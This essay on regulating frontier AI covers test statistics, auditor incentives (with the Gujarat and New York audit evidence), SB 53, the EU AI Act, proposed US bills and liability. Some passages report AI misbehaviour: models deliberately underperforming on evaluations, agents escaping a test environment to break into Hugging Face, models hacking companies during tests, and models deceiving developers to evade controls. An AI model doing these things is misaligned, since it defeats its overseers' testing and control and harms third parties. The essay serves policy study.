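If a model answers a fraction p of requests dangerously, the chance that 10,000 randomly chosen test requests produce no dangerous answers is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.03%. Testers who find no failures in 10,000 tests can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than three requests in 10,000 produce a dangerous answer. But if the model handles 100 million requests a day, that still allows for up to 30,000 dangerous answers daily. To be equally confident of fewer than one a day, the testers would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

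Real conditions are worse than this calculation assumes, because attackers do not choose their requests at random. A criminal may spend months looking for the one approach that works, and may combine the model with tools that the testers never tried. The model may also behave differently when tested, either because its developer trained it on similar tests or because it deliberately underperforms. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors keep their test questions secret from the developer and look for signs of deliberate underperformance. These precautions make a good result more believable, but they do not guarantee that the model is safe.

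The probability of a catastrophe depends on what a model can do, how many people try to misuse it, what else they need and how well their targets defend themselves. Even a perfect measurement of the model's capabilities would therefore not be enough to calculate that probability. For example, no agreed standard exists for using a model's score on a test of writing computer worms to estimate how many worms to expect.

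A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. If a model writes a working computer worm during an audit, that proves it can write worms, while a clean report only makes this ability less likely. Suppose one model in five has a dangerous flaw and an audit finds half of these flaws. After a clean report, the chance of a flaw falls from 20% to about 11%. The public has long expected a clean financial audit to rule out fraud, even though auditors promise much less. AI auditors could face the same misunderstanding, and a developer might use a limited audit to suggest that an expert had found its model safe.

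### Access, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Deeper access lets auditors find more, but it also creates risks. For example, a criminal would want to steal an evaluator's copy of the worm-writing model if it had no safeguards. Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks. Someone could steal the model, work out how to reproduce its abilities from its answers, tamper with it, or discover ways around its safeguards. Evaluators could accidentally expose secrets or have their login details stolen, and their access might continue after the work had ended.

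Hurel and colleagues argue that the dangers of giving evaluators access are still poorly understood, so developers restrict it out of caution and evaluators lack the information they need. They propose matching each kind of access to particular protections, such as giving evaluators only the access a test requires, for a limited time. The proposals draw on three workshops and other consultations with 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. Google supported the project. The report can therefore show what informed people worry about, but not how often evaluators leak secrets.

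Other industries have ways to show outsiders sensitive material. During a merger, for example, companies often put confidential records in a closed environment where only a separate team can examine them. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises or on computers that it monitors. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried out a system that prevents the evaluator from copying the model and the developer from learning the test questions. So far they have used it only on small models that were not in commercial use.

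The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. An audit may need specialists in machine learning, computer security and biological weapons, and many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct financial stake from leading an audit, but would let people with disclosed conflicts do specific technical work. They also suggest that several organisations could combine their expertise under one lead auditor responsible for the result. If a law suddenly required many more audits, there might not be enough good auditors to do them.

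### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who reports a serious flaw may lose the client. Suppose that an honest report would cost the auditor $5 million in future profit, while being caught hiding the flaw would cost it $20 million through the loss of its licence. An auditor interested only in profit would report the flaw if the chance of exposure were above 25%. Accounting fraud is often exposed eventually, but a flaw that only a catastrophe with a probability of 0.5% would reveal would probably never be discovered. Concern for its reputation therefore gives an auditor the least incentive to report flaws that could cause the rarest harms.

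Dishonest reporting also reduces the value of an audit to everyone else. In the example where a clean report lowered the chance of a flaw from 20% to 11%, a clean report from an auditor that hid four out of five flaws it found would lower it only to about 18%.

The best evidence on this problem comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test whether changing auditors' incentives would make auditors report more honestly and plants pollute less.

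The rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees (around $480), while a proper audit of a typical plant would have cost around 40,000. The researchers inferred that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

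The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new two-year system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had been more accurate.

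The researchers had the same engineers check a sample of plants under the old system, and found widespread false reporting. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found only 41% within it. Across all pollutants, auditors had reported nearly 85% of readings as within the limits, but the engineers found about 56%. At least a third of the readings that auditors reported as compliant were therefore false.

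False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms taking part.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It fell to 0.11 when the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

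The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The reductions in pollution seem to have come mainly from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. These penalties included cutting off a plant's water or electricity, which the regulator had done to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as one package, so they could not say how much each contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution levels when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not varied it at random. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Better pay, for instance, would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

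Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of frontier AI disclose their financial ties, avoid depending heavily on one client, and wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, like the one the United States set up for financial auditors after Enron collapsed. They regard new ways of paying auditors as urgent and want to see progress by the end of 2026.

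### When nobody acts on the result

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

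For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 published audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. It is impossible to tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, and each employer decides for itself whether it does any of these.

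Employers also had a reason to avoid finding out whether their hiring tools discriminated. Fines for noncompliance could in theory reach about $547,500 a year, according to *Null Compliance*, but evidence of discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. AI developers have a similar incentive, so some proposals would offer legal protection in return for an audit.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit that employers and software vendors had published by early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

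The published audits were often weak. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Just over half reported at least one ratio below 0.8, but the missing data could have hidden more such ratios. For audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could have been. Under the extreme assumption that all these applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% under a milder assumption.

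Some of these weaknesses came from the rules. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from many companies, even if little or none of the data comes from its own hiring. Auditors may use invented test data when there are too few real records, and one such audit contained scores from a random number generator. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring decision. An auditor could therefore find the software fair even if recruiters used it unfairly.

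Enforcement depended on complaints, but an applicant could rarely tell whether a tool was subject to the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which is responsible for enforcing the law, testified that it had not received a significant number of complaints. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports that the department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the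 Comptroller's staff found at least 17. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. They write for a consulting firm that carries out these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law led some employers to avoid automated tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. That could have reduced or increased discrimination, depending on whether the recruiters who made the decisions instead were fairer than the software. Too few employers published results for researchers to tell whether discrimination in the city rose or fell.

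### What carries over to catastrophic risk

An engineer in Gujarat could check whether an auditor had told the truth by putting a probe in a chimney. In New York, complete hiring records would at least show whom the software had rejected. Nobody can check an auditor's opinion about the chance that an AI model will help someone cause a disaster in the same way, because no instrument measures that chance.

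The findings about auditors' incentives apply more easily to AI. The auditors in Gujarat worked for the plants they examined, and a frontier developer that chooses and pays its auditor creates the same conflict of interest. Common proposals for AI include accreditation and the threat of losing it, but Gujarat already had both when its auditors were reporting false readings. The experiment added random assignment of auditors, payment from a central fund and surprise checks. Frontier developers could pay into a similar fund, but random assignment would be harder because there are so few developers and qualified auditors. A developer might also object to an auditor who had just seen a rival's secrets.

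A partial equivalent of the surprise checks would be for a second team to repeat a random sample of the first team's tests and read the same records. This would show whether the first team reported its results honestly and whether the developer followed its own procedures. If the first team also judged the remaining risk acceptable, the second team could only offer another opinion on that judgement.

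Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme that could go further, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An overseer of AI auditors could arrange for a developer to plant a dangerous flaw in a copy of its model and then count how many audit teams found it. A clean report would deserve little confidence if only two teams in ten found the flaw, and more if nine did. However, flaws that people know how to plant may be easier to find than ones they have not thought of.

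New York's experience shows the risk of letting companies decide whether an audit requirement applies to them. If a law covered only released models, a frontier developer could similarly opt out by keeping its riskiest system for internal use. The comparison is inexact because a regulator could watch a handful of frontier developers far more closely than thousands of employers.

Developers would also respond to whatever the auditors measured. When the dirtiest plants in Gujarat reduced their emissions, less pollution entered the rivers, even if many plants still exceeded the limits. However, a developer that gets a better score on a safety test involving computer worms may have made its model less dangerous, or may only have trained it to do well on that test. The auditor can investigate which is more likely, but someone else has to decide which tests a developer must run and what result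 should stop a release.

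## Regulation: disclosure duties, safety standards and approval before release

A legislature can let developers decide how to manage the risks of their models and when to release them, and require only that they publish those decisions. It can also require every developer to assess and reduce its models' risks, or forbid a release until an official approves it. California and New York have chosen disclosure, the European Union has imposed binding duties to manage risk, and members of the US Congress have proposed requiring approval before release.

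### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's Attorney General could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

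SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, became law a year later. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told NBC News that SB 1047 was more about liability and SB 53 more about transparency (reported by Schwarcz and Wolff). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the same shift in bills from New York and Michigan, and attributed it partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

Schwarcz and Wolff think California was right to require disclosure. They argue that mandatory reports would give officials and insurers the record of incidents and safeguards that cyber insurers never had. Congress did not order operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, and they believe that starting twenty years earlier would have taught everyone much more about which defences work. They concede that a regulator choosing safeguards for AI faces many of the same difficulties as an insurer.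 Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes a similar plan, in which the state begins with disclosure and uses the results to write later rules.

Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. An earlier version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required an annual independent audit from 2030, but the final law does not. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, late amendments excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation.

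### Disclosure and incident reports

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees in safety roles who report a serious danger, and the Attorney General enforces it.

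SB 53 sets no level of safety that a model must reach. Suppose the developer of the worm-writing model had promised in its framework to test such a model for three months. Releasing it early would break that promise and therefore the law. But early release would leave the developer $150 million better off, and the penalty for one violation is at most $1 million. So the law has to work mainly through how other people use the disclosed information. Customers might leave, or an injured person might sue and use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. The $1 million limit does not apply to damages in such a lawsuit.

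A developer that had promised only "appropriate testing" would probably not have broken its commitments. Disclosure therefore gives companies some reason to promise less, unless customers or investors compare safety frameworks and reward the more demanding ones.

How much officials learn depends on which incidents developers have to report. According to the Assembly analysis, the late amendments narrowed several categories to incidents that actually cause harm. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI announced that it was responsible (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Nine days after that, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests that were still connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding.

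Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. These break-ins seem to count only if they fit a separate category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California officials might not hear about many of the near misses they would learn most from.

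Congress has considered wider definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a June 2026 draft dropped the requirement of actual harm but left out deceptive models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that grew out of this draft, covers deception and loss of control without injury, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require much the same as SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first, which would still not be enough to change the worm developer's calculation.

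### Binding duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce risks as well as describe them. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model (including by attacking it), assess and mitigate its systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents.

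These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter decides in advance how much risk it will accept from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It then tests whether the model stays within those limits, usually with outside evaluators, and sends a report to the EU's AI Office. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards or withhold the model. It has two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the kind of harm.

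Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

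The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the developer of the worm-writing model had a turnover of $20 billion, it could be fined up to $600 million. If the regulator catches one breach in four, a fine of that size would just cancel out the expected profit from early release. A smaller company, or one that expected a fine well below the maximum, would still profit by releasing early.

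Companies in Europe still propose their own limits on acceptable risk, though they have to justify them to the AI Office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in Europe and the United States around safety frameworks of this kind. The frameworks' effect on catastrophic risk depends heavily on how demanding the companies make them.

### Approval before release

Drug companies in the United States must run a series of trials before they can sell a drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results, and selling the drug is illegal until the agency approves it. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), call this approval regulation, meaning government licensing that depends on a required minimum of experimentation.

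Requiring approval before release changes a developer's incentives more than a fine does. The developer of the worm-writing model could earn nothing from it before producing convincing evidence of safety, so the developer would want to run the three months of tests quickly and well. The agency would not have to discover a breach afterwards. A company might also abandon a dangerous model early if it expected the agency to reject it.

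Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. A drug is a fixed substance, whereas developers keep updating their models and other companies adapt them, so it is unclear what the agency would approve and who would have to apply. Researchers running a drug trial know which illnesses and side effects to count, but nobody has a full list of the ways an AI model could do harm or knows how likely each one is. A bad drug also mostly injures the people who take it, while a computer worm made with an AI model can harm people who never used the model, which a trial with volunteers would not reveal. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

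The quality of the tests also determines whether delays are worth their cost. Suppose an agency holds back every model that an early test flags, but only a fraction f of those models are as dangerous as the worm-writing one. Each delay costs $200 million and avoids $500 million of expected harm if the model really is dangerous. On average, the delays pay for themselves only if

f × $500 million > $200 million

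which means that at least 40% of the flagged models must be dangerous. Officials may tolerate a lower share, because the public will blame them for a disaster but will seldom notice the benefits of a model they delayed.

The US government already looks at some AI models before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies for up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models. Compliance is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* in Tom's Hardware.

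CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 officials forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. They used export controls, which Congress did not write to test whether a model is safe.

### Three bills in Congress

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing of AI models before release. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to give the Department of Energy whatever it needed, including code, training data and model weights (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Three newer proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*, would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

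They found the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July divides developers by size. Those with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a framework and undergo an annual compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending must also hire a licensed, private independent verification organisation to assess continuously whether their safeguards are adequate.

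Under the July bill, a model's safeguards are good enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Releasing the worm-writing model early carries $1 billion of expected harm (a 1% chance of $100 billion in harm). If the model brought $5 billion of benefits, it would pass, even though another three months of testing would cost $200 million and avoid $500 million of that expected harm. A verifier that applied this benchmark literally would stop a model that does more harm than good, but would not consider whether the developer could cheaply make a passing model safer.

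A verifier that finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for a renewable 90 days on a full one. The developer can demand a hearing and go to court. It is unclear whether a 1% chance of a worm at some point after release would count as imminent.

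Defying such an order could cost up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over three months, far more than the $150 million the worm developer would gain by releasing early. The limit for breaching the ordinary duties is $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting three months would cost at most $90 million, less than the developer's gain.

The bill has changed since July. The original would have stopped states from imposing new duties like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revision under which more protective state laws would survive, but the full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision also expands incident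 reporting and adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the revision.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It comes closest to drug-style licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations to do the testing.

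Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a discussion draft in early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use would cover the case of a worm escaping from a laboratory, which a check only before release would miss. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

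The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues believe CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Their main criticism is that most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

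Congress has passed none of these proposals, and only the SAFE AI Act has a current Republican sponsor, Maloy. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will control both houses, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

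### What officials can know

All three bills depend on someone outside the company being able to judge how dangerous a model is. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70% of new AI PhDs, so officials face the same shortage of independent experts as auditors do.

Supporters of approval can reply that the FDA also knows less about a new drug than the manufacturer does. The agency puts the burden of proof on the company and needs only enough expertise to assess the evidence. This reply is weaker for AI because the FDA can rely on decades of agreement about how to run a trial, while AI evaluators still disagree about what makes a good test.

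An agency also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposal by OpenAI, concludes that mandatory testing would be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. An understaffed agency might approve models without proper scrutiny or delay them all. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the July bill establishes its regulator in a single line among the definitions. The regulator would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks, license the verification organisations and decide which changes to a model are substantial.

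Private verifiers could supply some of the missing expertise and pay higher salaries than a government. But few exist yet, and the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine. The SAFE AI Act follows that approach, though the government would still have to recruit testers from the companies they would inspect.

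### Outdated rules and missed models

Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes private verification, argues that legislators should not try to write perfect, permanent rules, because the technology changes faster than the law. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, he recommends a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. These verifiers could update their tests without waiting for a new statute. However, a lenient verifier, like a lenient auditor, might not be exposed until a catastrophe happened.

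Legislators can also set a general duty and leave the details to a document that is easier to change, as the EU did with its code of practice. Congress sometimes moves quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, reports that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduction in seven weeks. But introducing a bill is easier than passing it, and developers could release several new generations of models during the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act.

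Thresholds based on computing power are especially likely to become outdated. As training methods improve, a developer can build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations and avoid the rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets the regulator raise its thresholds to exempt harmless large models, but not lower them to cover dangerous smaller ones. Any change to the definition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would need a vote in Congress.

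Supporters of these thresholds usually argue that developers know how much computing power they will use before training starts, and can prepare. Nobody has to test a model to find out whether the rules apply. A threshold based on abilities would fit the danger better, but the abilities have to be measured first. The June executive order uses a threshold based on abilities and directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to build a classified test of which models qualify. The EU combines the two methods, because the Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold if its abilities warrant it.

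The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds leave a different gap. A company that had spent $9 billion on AI would not need a verifier, even if its models were as capable as those of a rival that had spent $11 billion.

### Capture and political misuse

Regulated companies often gain influence over their regulator, which economists call capture. Hatheway objected to the White House's plans for model reviews in May 2026 partly because company executives were to help design them. OpenAI has called for mandatory federal testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI is motivated by both real concern and self-interest, because large companies can more easily afford such tests and cheaper Chinese models might lose access to the American market.

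Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and it would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before stopping a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The plants in Gujarat also paid their auditors directly, and the auditors' false readings suggest that a ban on payment by result would not be enough.

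A developer that already takes care may support a rule because it wants its rivals to do the same, so a company's support does not make a rule bad. Legislators can also include some safeguards. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and have Congress's own auditors report each year on the verifiers' independence. Government evaluators embedded at a developer would not depend on it for fees, but they might come to share its views or hope to work there.

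A government could also abuse the power to block a model for political ends. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that early government access could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the company sued. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines, written findings and court review would limit such abuse better than the improvised use of export controls did, but they would also give developers more ways to delay a justified order.

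### Whether developers keep their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments to the Biden administration. The average score was 53%, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the public could not tell whether a company had kept this commitment. The company may still have had security measures and kept them secret for good reasons.

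In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company could comply fully with a framework that scores 8%. The scores cover only what the companies wrote, and their actual practice could be better or worse.

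Disclosure has not steadily improved. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the companies and the questions between the two years, so the fall does not prove that any particular company became more secretive.

These studies mostly cover behaviour before SB 53 took effect, so they can serve as a baseline. A later rise in the scores would be hard to attribute to the law, because the same developers have also come under the EU's duties. In September 2026, six companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House that commits them to internal controls and outside reviews (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December (CNA,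 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

Incident reporting is harder to assess because researchers need to know about the incidents that companies did not report, and the study of 1,123 public incident reports omits those. Hugging Face's experience suggests one way to find some of them, since the victim of a break-in may disclose it before the developer does. A regulator could compare reports from victims and developers, then count the incidents that developers left out. This method would miss failures that stayed inside the company.

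### Randomised workplace inspections in California

A study of workplace safety measured something much closer to the harm itself. California's workplace safety agency selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not.

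Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business. The agency had chosen which workplaces to inspect at random, so the difference was unlikely to be the result of safer companies being inspected more often.

The researchers could measure injuries because workers are hurt every year and claim compensation from insurers. These claims were a better source than employers' own injury logs. Inspectors check the logs, so an employer that started to record injuries properly after a visit would have seemed to become more dangerous. The researchers could also follow hundreds of similar workplaces for several years.

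The result is good evidence that inspectors who can impose penalties make companies safer when the hazards are familiar. An inspector knows what a missing machine guard looks like and how to fix it, but an official inside an AI company would often be looking for hazards that nobody has yet described. Researchers also could not easily repeat the experiment with AI companies, because there are only about five frontier developers and few governments would choose at random which of them to leave uninspected.

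## Choosing between the instruments and combining them

California's workplace inspectors could recognise the hazards they were sent to find. Where officials lack that knowledge, a legislature can let the company choose its own precautions and make it pay for any harm it causes. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two approaches using four tests: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

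*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a mathematical companion to that article, uses the example of someone who chops down a tree and hits a neighbour's garage. The owner of the tree knows more about it than any official could and can probably afford the repairs, and the neighbour knows whom to sue. Liability suits this case well, but is much less suited to asbestos or a nuclear accident, where the damage may exceed everything the company owns and victims may struggle to trace the cause of an illness that appears decades later. Governments regulate such risks heavily, and Shavell thought this overall pattern of liability and regulation roughly rational.

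### The four tests applied to AI

A frontier developer knows how it trained its model and what its own tests found. It knows less about who might misuse the model, and intelligence agencies may understand that better. Weil emphasises what regulators don't know, and prefers liability because it gives companies a reason to use what they learn. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry more about overconfident companies, because even a well-informed developer will ignore the threat of damages if it wrongly believes its model is harmless.

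The second test favours regulation for the largest harms. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that a regulator or tax authority can charge for expected harm, which is far smaller than the harm itself. Releasing the worm-writing model early adds $500 million of expected harm, and a large developer could pay a charge of that size, whereas the worm would do $100 billion of damage. Weil's punitive damages for near misses also charge for expected harm, but they help only with catastrophes that are likely to be preceded by a near miss.

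Weil also disagrees with van der Merwe and colleagues about whether developers would escape lawsuits, partly because they consider different harms. Weil's example is a drug trial, whose participants know who recruited them. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a criminal who builds a worm with a model's help, and the victims may never learn which model it was. Investigators would examine a catastrophe much more thoroughly than an ordinary theft, but the worst catastrophes might leave no working court to hear the claim.

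The fourth test, the cost of running the system, usually favours liability. Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive, but courts incur these costs only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. For frontier AI this advantage is small, because there are only about five companies to supervise and even the deepest audits might cost several million dollars a year each. The more serious drawback of regulation is that it delays useful models, which this test does not cover.

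By these tests, the case for regulation gets stronger as the possible harm grows. Liability keeps its advantages for harms that a developer could pay for and that victims could trace to the developer.

### Why Shavell would usually use both

In Shavell's mathematical model, companies differ in how much harm, H, they would cause in an accident. Each company knows its own H, but the regulator knows only how H varies across the industry. A company that faces liability alone chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

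x + p(x) × q × min(H, W)

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, q the chance that victims sue, and W the company's assets. More dangerous companies take more care, up to the point where the harm exceeds their assets. They all take too little if victims might not sue, and so does any company that could not pay in full.

If a regulator cannot tell which companies are more dangerous, it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits a company of average danger, so the safest companies spend too much on safety and the most dangerous too little. If the companies are also liable for harm, the regulator can lower the standard. The safest companies then avoid needless expense, and the threat of damages makes the more dangerous ones do more than the standard requires.

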